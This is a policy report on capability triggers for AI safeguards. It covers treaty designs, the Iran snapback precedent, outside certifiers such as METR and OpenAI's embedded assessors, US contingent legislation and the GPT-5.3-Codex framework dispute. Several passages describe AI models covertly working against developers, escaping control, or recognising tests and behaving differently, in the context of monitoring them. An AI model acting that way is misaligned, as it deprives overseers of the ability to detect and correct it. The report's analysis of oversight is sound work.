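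Dates worked for OpenAI and Microsoft because they were dividing money, which can be divided by date. A rule meant to prevent the release of a dangerous model can't be replaced as easily, because a payment cap is no substitute for a safeguard. The 2019 clause was also meant as a safeguard, to keep AGI out of a commercial licence. That restriction ended in October 2025, when Microsoft's licence was extended to models built after AGI. The restriction was supposed to benefit the public, which was not a party to the contract.

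## What would an international agreement with triggers look like?

Microsoft and OpenAI could settle their dispute over AGI by negotiating money and dates. Governments would find an AI treaty with a trigger harder to agree on, because it would require a state to stop a project it wants to continue. Most of the evidence that the trigger had been met would be in that state's own data centres, and no outside body can force the United States or China to comply.

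Designs for agreements of this kind existed by early December 2026, but no government had accepted one. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding, but it sets out principles and has no capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work together to identify thresholds for severe risk. They didn't settle on any, and China did not sign. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that President Trump, after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed the same month, sets no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's report on the signing.

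### Three designs compared

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and adds its own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much stricter draft by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants nobody to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until it can be done safely. The newest proposal is *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026. It is an essay, so it leaves out most of the clauses a treaty would have.

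| Clause | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | A compute threshold, number left open | Ban above 10^24 operations, approval needed above 10^22 | Evolving limits, perhaps measured by perplexity |
| What stops a model | An audit finds unacceptable risk | The size of the run, or alarming abilities in a monitored run | Too little proof of safeguards |
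| Who can order a stop | National AI safety institutes | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Not stated |
| Who moves the limit | The institutes | The technical body's head for 30 days, then the US and China jointly | Not stated |
| Who enforces it | Each state | Each state, with sanctions or stronger measures against violators | Not stated |

### Audit first, then pause

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses compute as a filter, as LawAI recommends. A model above the compute threshold goes to an AI safety institute, one of the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. The institute evaluates it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the states in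 the treaty must make sure its development pauses.

Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the institutes, and the proposals they reviewed differ widely, with suggested thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. One draft would allow training above 10^23 operations only in a joint international laboratory and forbid it altogether above 2.5 × 10^25. The proposals also differ on how often to revise the threshold, from yearly at a meeting in Geneva to every couple of months.

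The treaty's standard for passing a model is also ambiguous. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states have to pause a model only if the institutes determine that it does. A model that leaves the testers unsure would fail the first standard without triggering a pause. That could easily be the usual result, because the UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

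Scholefield and colleagues also suggest that institutes could demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. American nuclear regulators have a similar numerical goal, that the chance of damage to a new reactor's core should be less than one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has an equally good way to estimate the chance that an AI model will escape control, so putting such a number in a treaty would mostly shift the argument from what the limit should be to how to calculate the risk.

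### Ban first, then adjust

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training above 10^24 operations that would apply from the start, with no trigger. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that line. The ban would cover the small model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen, which took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and fell outside all three American state laws. Developers could keep using their existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

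A run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only methods on an approved list.

The draft limits compute only as a second choice to limiting what models can do. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and after training, a government would have to control everyone who runs the model as well as everyone who trains one. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which would not work as a test either. It instead presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, much as the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

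A cap on unmonitored chips would make the limits enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so someone cheating with an unmonitored cluster of that size would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

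Better algorithms would undermine this. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years, and in a little over four years the unmonitored cluster could reach it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms. This is probably its most intrusive clause, and Scher and colleagues say they don't like it. The draft also allows the limits to be changed.

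The head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. If a company published a method that halved the compute needed for a dangerous ability, the head could halve the limit the next morning, but the old limit would return after thirty days if either country objected.

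Before a training run starts, either country's inspectors can stop it by withholding approval. Once it is under way, the technical body can pause it if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which is the draft's one real capability trigger. But either country can veto the technical body's decisions, including a pause as the draft is worded, so a country whose laboratory has just trained something alarming could block the order to stop.

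Both countries would have to agree to lift the ban, which is the safer default for a clause that ends a safeguard. The suggested conditions for lifting it include a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend, and a consensus that its methods would work for superintelligence. These conditions are hard to measure, but a dispute over whether they had been met would leave the ban in place.

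### What OpenAI proposed, and what it left out

People were discussing a cap on intelligence before OpenAI took up the idea. In October, Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that it had been a main topic at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and nonprofits. He attributed the new urgency partly to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI wants to keep building more capable AI while limiting how far superintelligence exceeds people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two principles of OpenAI's proposal. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. The burden of proof is on the developer, so it should wait if the result is unclear. If somebody other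 than the developer judges the proof, this requirement is also stricter than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI judges its own safeguards.

The post doesn't specify who that would be, where the first limit would be set, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. It also doesn't define "enough" safeguards. Its only hint about what would count as enough is that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

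That might be easier to test than it sounds. An outside team could instruct a model to misbehave secretly, give its activity records to the developer's monitors, and count how many of the violations they catch. Governments would still have to decide what catch rate to require, and a model might behave differently when no one has told it to misbehave. But unlike perplexity, this test would measure the safeguard itself.

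Tying the limit to human abilities is riskier. If "human abilities" includes what people can do with AI tools, each new model makes people more capable, which loosens the limit for the next one. A treaty would need a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI's framework uses.

The most detailed criticism so far was aimed at a similar plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose essay came out on the same day as OpenAI's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on choices that developers and societies make. He proposes principles for legislation, including a government power to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Much of the reply also applies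 to OpenAI's plan, because both plans would hold back a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than block particular models. Given the current state of risk assessment, disputed judgment calls about particular models seem unavoidable, while inspectors can count chips with less room for argument. Lifland still supports the power to block models because, in Lifland's view, companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interest against their own. Capping compute makes sense for a treaty between rivals who distrust each other, though a cap would miss gains from better algorithms.

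Lifland and Amodei also disagree about time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an international deal. Amodei rarely mentions such a deal in his essay.

### Pausing in order to negotiate

Crossing a threshold could also trigger a pause or negotiations. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops the relevant work and tells the other developers, who stop too. They resume once adequate precautions are in place. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a similar scheme for governments, in which crossing a capability threshold would start a pause and an international negotiation.

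This design is attractive because talks would begin once the danger was visible but before the leading state had pulled too far ahead. The weak point is how the pause ends. If it expires on a fixed day, the leading state can refuse every offer until then and resume development. If it lasts until everyone agrees, a state that is behind can stall while it catches up, perhaps in secret.

A short pause would also leave little time to bargain. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group likes the idea but estimates from its modelling, with great uncertainty, that the rule would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. For comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and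 off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991.

Lifland would skip the trigger and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. Research would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. This plan avoids disputes over whether a threshold has been reached, but it puts the most demanding step first, when the fewest people are convinced it is needed.

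### Agreeing now, acting later

The other way to save time is to negotiate the terms before AI capabilities reach the threshold. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government in July to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. One comment published with the statement warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

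States may also find it easier to sign before they know who will be ahead. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a race to build very powerful AI. Winning is worth 10 to a state, losing costs it 10, and stopping together is worth 0. There is also a 5 percent chance that the race ends in a disaster that costs each of them 100. With these invented numbers, the expected value of racing for each state is:

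0.95 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10) − 0.05 × 100 = −5

Both should sign an agreement to stop. If, a few years later, one state has a 90 percent chance of winning, its expected payoff from continuing becomes 0.95 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) − 5, or 2.6.

| | Racing, if disaster is 5% likely | Racing, if disaster is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, before anyone is ahead | −5 | −20 |
| The state with a 90% chance of winning | +2.6 | −13.6 |
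| The state with a 10% chance of winning | −12.6 | −26.4 |

At a risk of 5 percent, the leader now does better by breaking the agreement, but at 20 percent it does better by keeping it, even with a large lead. The choice changes at about 7.4 percent. Whether a conditional agreement holds therefore depends heavily on what the leading state believes about the danger when the trigger operates, and good evidence at that point might matter as much as the wording of the clause.

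Countries already have some idea of who is ahead, though. In 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States therefore has more reason than China to refuse a deal, unless it concludes, as Lifland does, that its lead doesn't give it enough time to make superintelligence safe.

States could instead agree early on a framework convention, which sets general obligations and leaves the details to later protocols, as they did on climate change. This is easier to sign than an agreement with a trigger because it postpones the hard terms. But states then have to negotiate those terms after a leader has emerged. A trigger is meant to avoid this by settling the terms beforehand.

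### Leaving, or denying that the threshold is near

Most treaties let a state withdraw. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. An AI treaty that does little until a threshold is reached would have the same weakness, because the burden on members would be almost nothing in the early years and become heavy when the treaty is needed most.

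It would be easier for a government to deny that a trigger had been reached than to leave the agreement. It could postpone a test, move its best model into a military programme or insist that a high score was a fluke. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have their treaty cover military models too, which would close off the second option. But they note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country. The state with the most to lose from a finding would then hold much of the evidence for it. Scher and colleagues propose counting chips and approving training runs in advance, which would leave governments less to deny but would also restrict many harmless models.

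States can discourage withdrawal with economic penalties. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. One proposal in their review would require members to restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack certification. Scher and colleagues would allow only members to own or run large stocks of AI chips. Either measure could keep a country that depends on imports in the agreement, but would put much less pressure on the United States or China. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

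### The Iran snapback

Diplomats faced a version of this problem in 2015. Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, including those imposed by the UN Security Council. If Iran later broke the deal, restoring the UN sanctions would normally require a Council vote, which Russia or China could veto.

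Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any state that took part in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution *keeping* the sanctions relief in place. If it passed nothing, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no other member could veto their return. This procedure, known as "snapback", was due to end with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

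The first attempt to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback mechanism failed because of a dispute over who was entitled to use it. The United States left the deal in 2018 but sent a notification to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that the Security Council resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other country carried on as before. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

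The second attempt went further. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, when the deal's limit was 3.67 percent, and international inspectors estimated that it had more than 400 kilograms of the 60 percent material. France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August. They offered to delay for up to six months if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its stockpile and returned to talks, but they could not wait long because their power to restore sanctions would expire in October. An expiry date on a trigger gives the countries that hold it a reason to use it before that date, even if waiting would be better.

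On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to use a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time.

Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European states had broken their own promises under the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, so their notification had no legal effect. In October, Russia, China and Iran declared that the resolution had expired on schedule. The European Union and the United Kingdom restored their sanctions. Governments now disagree about which UN sanctions on Iran are in force, and the Council committee that supervises them decides by consensus, which gives Russia and China another way to obstruct.

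An AI treaty could borrow the reversed default. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an emergency tightening of the compute limit lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. If it instead stayed in force unless both voted to cancel it, neither could remove it alone. This change would make a false trigger more harmful, since a country that was behind would have a strong reason to keep an unnecessary limit in place. Having the technical body start the process, rather than a rival government, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

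However, a reversed default can't make a state comply. Snapback worked as far as it did because France, Germany and the United Kingdom could apply sanctions without Russia's help, but they could not have used it to make Iran stop enriching uranium. Similarly, a reversed default could cut off a state's access to foreign chips, markets or cloud services thirty days after a finding, because other states control those. A pause in an American or Chinese data centre would still require an order from that country's government.

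## Who decides that the trigger has been met?

Any state in the Iran nuclear deal could start snapback, the return of UN sanctions, by sending a letter to the Security Council. AI rules usually let only one party declare that a trigger has been met, and in 2026, outside the EU, that party was nearly always the company that built the model. Outside evaluators gained much better access to Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, but none of them could make a finding that was binding on either company.

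The table compares the possible certifiers for a trigger that starts a safeguard. "Yes" means declaring that a model has crossed the threshold.

| Certifier | Access to evidence | Skill | Speed | Independence | What a yes means for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | High | Days | None | Delay and expense |
| Hired evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | High, but few people have it | Weeks or months | Partial | Perhaps less work or access later |
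| Expert panel | Whatever others send it | High | Months, if members have other jobs | Good, if members have no stake | Little beyond reputation |
| Regulator | Can demand it by law | Uneven | Months | Good, though companies lobby it | Lawsuits, and blame if it is wrong |
| Minister or president | All that the government holds | Depends on advisers | Days, if willing | Free of the company but not of politics | Effects on allies, industry and elections |
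| Legislature | Hearings and reports | Low | Months or years | Elected, and heavily lobbied | Angry voters or donors |
| Published number | Only the quantity it measures | None needed | Immediate | Depends on who does the measuring | Nothing |

The people who know most about a model usually have the most to lose if the trigger is declared met. Others would decide more slowly and with less evidence. An expert panel that met four times a year, for example, could have missed the entire 25-day Astra episode.

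A trigger tied to a published number comes closest to working without anyone to certify that it has been met. Since 1975, the United States has raised Social Security pensions by a formula based on a price index, with no vote in Congress. The state AI laws use their threshold of 10^26 operations similarly, except that each company counts its own operations. But political pressure can then fall on whoever does the measuring. On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the price index, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth.

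### METR's staff at Anthropic

A developer can decide for itself whether the trigger has been met and let outsiders check its work. Anthropic's terms for these outside checks changed quickly in 2026. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

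Anthropic had the right to veto publication of some of this early criticism, but it didn't use the veto or redact anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had this right and that the review was based only on the company's internal report.

The terms improved on 15 October, when Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

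METR and Anthropic disagreed publicly about Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version that METR saw. The public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic conceded that the factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

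If the threshold is a factor of two, an estimate of 1.97 can't settle whether Anthropic has reached it. A certifier who requires proof would say it hasn't, while one who treats the threshold as met until that can be ruled out would say it has. METR's access mattered because people who had read only the public report would not have known how close the call was. But METR's view had no formal effect, because Anthropic remains its own certifier.

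The public also can't check METR's reasoning. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR was able to publish its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

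In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. An accountant can audit a company's books because accounting has agreed rules. But nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and researchers will struggle to develop one if the evidence stays private.

A harsher critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), concludes that it is not. It argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its two critical reviews are some evidence that it will contradict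 Anthropic despite those ties. The objection about revocation is harder to answer, because METR has its role at Anthropic's invitation.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Outside testers used to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such late testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model might also recognise that somebody is testing it. A certifier who sees only the finished model checks too late for a trigger that covers a company's internal use of the model, like OpenAI's Critical threshold.

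In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involved four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
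| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first, with a test of OpenAI's monitoring planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The four study alignment and safeguards, and none has the job of deciding whether a model has reached High or Critical. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group therefore still makes the capability findings, without the kind of outside check METR gave Anthropic.

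Limits on what an assessor can publish would also matter. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on its requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Astra was such a model in August. If an assessor on those terms had found something alarming in Astra then, it could have told the oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the unredacted report, but not the public.

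Apollo's team can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its limits essential.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners but had not kept Altman's promise. Transluce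 itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### California's list of qualified assessors

Both companies chose their own evaluators. California wants to establish who is qualified for the work through SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The bill's sponsor expects it to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The enacted text gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

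An applicant will have to show that it has technical skill and that the companies it assesses don't control it. A company may pay its assessor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, though an assessor may still hope for repeat business from a satisfied client.

The law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. However, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, so fear of lawsuits may lead some developers to hire one. An earlier version would have gone further by having a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI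 auditors.

OpenAI backed both bills, but Lehane wrote that the company would prefer federally required assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information. Until Congress passes such rules, California will have approved assessors, but their findings won't trigger any legal duty.

### Europe's scientists and the government testers

In the EU, independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a risky AI model, but the Commission decides whether to act. The Commission selects a panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the legal test for systemic risk. The alert must set out facts and reasons.

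The EU's scientific panel doesn't have to wait for a company to make a declaration, unlike the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025. It can't enter a laboratory, but it can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, and the Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. However, the panel would have no reason to ask about a model it had never heard of.

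Government testing institutes have more technical staff of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models under agreements with developers. They don't need the developers' money, but they depend on the developers' cooperation. The American centre is also part of the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American industry. A statute could give such an institute a right of access and make its findings official, which would combine most of the strengths in the table.

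### What American law allows

Congress can pass a law whose effect depends on an official later finding that some condition has been met. Lawyers call this contingent legislation. In 1810, for example, Congress offered to revive a trade ban against Britain if France stopped seizing American ships and Britain did not. President Madison proclaimed that France had stopped, and the Supreme Court upheld the resulting ban in 1813. But Madison had relied on a French promise that Napoleon didn't keep, so the ban took effect even though its condition had not been met.

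The leading case is *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. It required the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", and it listed the duties that would then apply. Importers argued that Congress had handed its taxing power to the president. The Court agreed that Congress can't give away its power to make law, but held that it hadn't done so here. Congress had already decided what would happen, and the president was "the mere agent of the law-making department" in finding whether the condition held. Two justices rejected that reasoning, arguing that judging what is "unreasonable" takes more than finding a fact.

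Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate power to an official if the statute gives an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down statutes for failing this test in only two cases, both in 1935, and it upheld another broad delegation in June 2025. Even a vague AI trigger would therefore probably survive today, but a factual one would be safer if the Court became stricter. Justice Gorsuch, who wants a stricter test, wrote in a 2019 dissent that Congress may make a rule's application depend on executive fact-finding.

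Congress would also be on weak ground if it made a private evaluator's verdict binding by itself, because in 1936 the Court objected strongly to a law that let coal producers set binding terms for their competitors. It could safely have the evaluator report to an official who can accept or reject the finding. But Congress can't reserve the power to cancel that official's decision on its own. Since a 1983 ruling, both chambers have had to pass a measure and present it to the president, who is likely to defend an official he appointed.

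*Field* would comfortably support the sample clause in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. The paper proposes that some AI rules start only when software can do most of the compliance work cheaply, and its sample clause would ban exporting certain models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce, "in their reasonable discretion", finds that an automated test can identify the models the ban covers. The test must wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of harmless models, miss no more than 1 percent of covered ones and cost at most $10,000 per model.

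The Secretary would struggle to apply the clause, despite its apparent precision. To be 95 percent confident that the test misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, evaluators would have to run it on about 300 such models without a single miss, and nobody is likely to have that many. The Secretary would have to rely on "reasonable discretion" instead, and one who opposed the ban could wait indefinitely for better data.

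### How presidents certified Pakistan

The Pressler Amendment gave a similar decision to the president, with far more at stake. Congress passed it in 1985, when it suspected that Pakistan was building a nuclear weapon. American aid and arms sales to Pakistan would stop unless the president certified in writing, each fiscal year, that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one. This was a rule-out standard in form, because a president in doubt should have let the aid end.

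But the Reagan administration needed Pakistan. Soviet troops had occupied Afghanistan since 1979, and the United States was arming the resistance through Pakistan. The administration had already resisted a stricter Senate draft that would have required the president to certify that Pakistan wasn't developing a device either, which he could hardly have done.

The word "possess" could be read narrowly. A country could enrich the uranium, perfect the design and store the parts separately, and still arguably not possess a bomb. Reagan certified every year, and he reminded Congress that the legal question was possession, not whether Pakistan had developed the relevant capacities. The certifications continued after Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, told *Time* magazine in 1987 that his country could build a bomb whenever it wished.

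The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush certified once more that October but declined to in October 1990, which cut off aid worth more than $500 million a year. By then, American intelligence had concluded that Pakistan's nuclear programme had advanced further. Both the evidence and the politics had changed, and it is hard to separate their effects. Still, presidents gave Pakistan the benefit of the doubt while the Afghan war made it valuable. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

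The amendment had no waiver. A president who thought that Pakistan probably had a bomb, but that the Afghan war mattered more, could lawfully continue aid only by certifying that Pakistan had no bomb. Because Congress had fixed the consequence, the pressure to continue aid became pressure to change the finding. In 1995 Congress exempted most economic aid instead, without pretending that the facts about the bomb had changed.

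The Glenn Amendment, a 1994 law, worked differently because its threshold was a nuclear explosion, which anyone with a seismometer could detect. President Clinton imposed sanctions on India two days after its first test in May 1998, and on Pakistan within days of its own. Farmers and exporters then lobbied Congress about the sanctions, but did not dispute that the tests had happened. By October Congress had exempted farm credits and given the president power to waive most of the other sanctions for a year.

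Few AI thresholds will be as easy to observe as an explosion. A president might have to certify that the leading American model couldn't help a novice build a weapon while the country was racing China and its armed forces were using that same model. That president would be in much the same position as Reagan, and "meaningful" assistance is at least as open to interpretation as "possess".

### Separating the finding from the response

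American wildlife law separates the two decisions that the Pressler Amendment combined. Officials must decide whether a species is endangered "solely" on the best scientific and commercial data available, so they can't consider what protecting it would cost. A committee of senior officials can later exempt a project whose benefits clearly outweigh those of protecting the species, but it has to say that it is putting the project first.

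There are arguments for giving both jobs to one body. The people who tested a model know best which safeguards would work on it, and a second body would need time to catch up. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group largely does both jobs, which helped the company move quickly on Astra, but it also meant that the people judging whether Astra was Critical knew exactly what burdens that rating would impose.

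The case for separating the finding from the response is stronger under a statute. A testing institute could publish its finding without weighing the effect on jobs or on the race with China, and a minister could then decide the response and give reasons. But the minister might do nothing, as Anthropic was free to do when METR questioned its early-warning threshold. A law could prevent that by making the finding automatically trigger modest duties, such as tighter security and a report to the regulator, and leaving only the drastic step of halting development to the minister. The institute would also have less reason to bias its finding if it knew that only modest duties would follow automatically.

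## How are disputes over a trigger settled?

Even with an independent certifier, a developer may think a regulator has declared a trigger too early, or outsiders may think a developer has ignored one. Twice in 2026, outsiders accused OpenAI of ignoring its own thresholds, and no one with authority over the company decided who was right in either case. The European Union has a procedure for such disputes, but a ruling could take longer than a model stays at the frontier.

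### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that it was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In the most realistic test, a set of simulated network attacks, it succeeded in 80 percent of the scenarios, against 53 percent for the previous Codex model. OpenAI considered such scores necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an attack. It couldn't rule out High ability, so it applied safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote without that caution that the model "hits" High, Fortune (2026) reported.

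Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The group alleged that OpenAI lacked a required safeguard against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed this safeguard only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also called its framework's wording ambiguous.

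| Text | What it provides | Whose reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards for High cyber ability | Protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Framework, description of the cyber risk | A model that could escape OpenAI's controls is a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Framework, entry on long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards for a model that is High in any tracked category | The Midas Project's |
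| System card for GPT-5.3-Codex | Protection needed only when High cyber ability and long-range autonomy occur together | OpenAI's, but OpenAI wrote it for this release |

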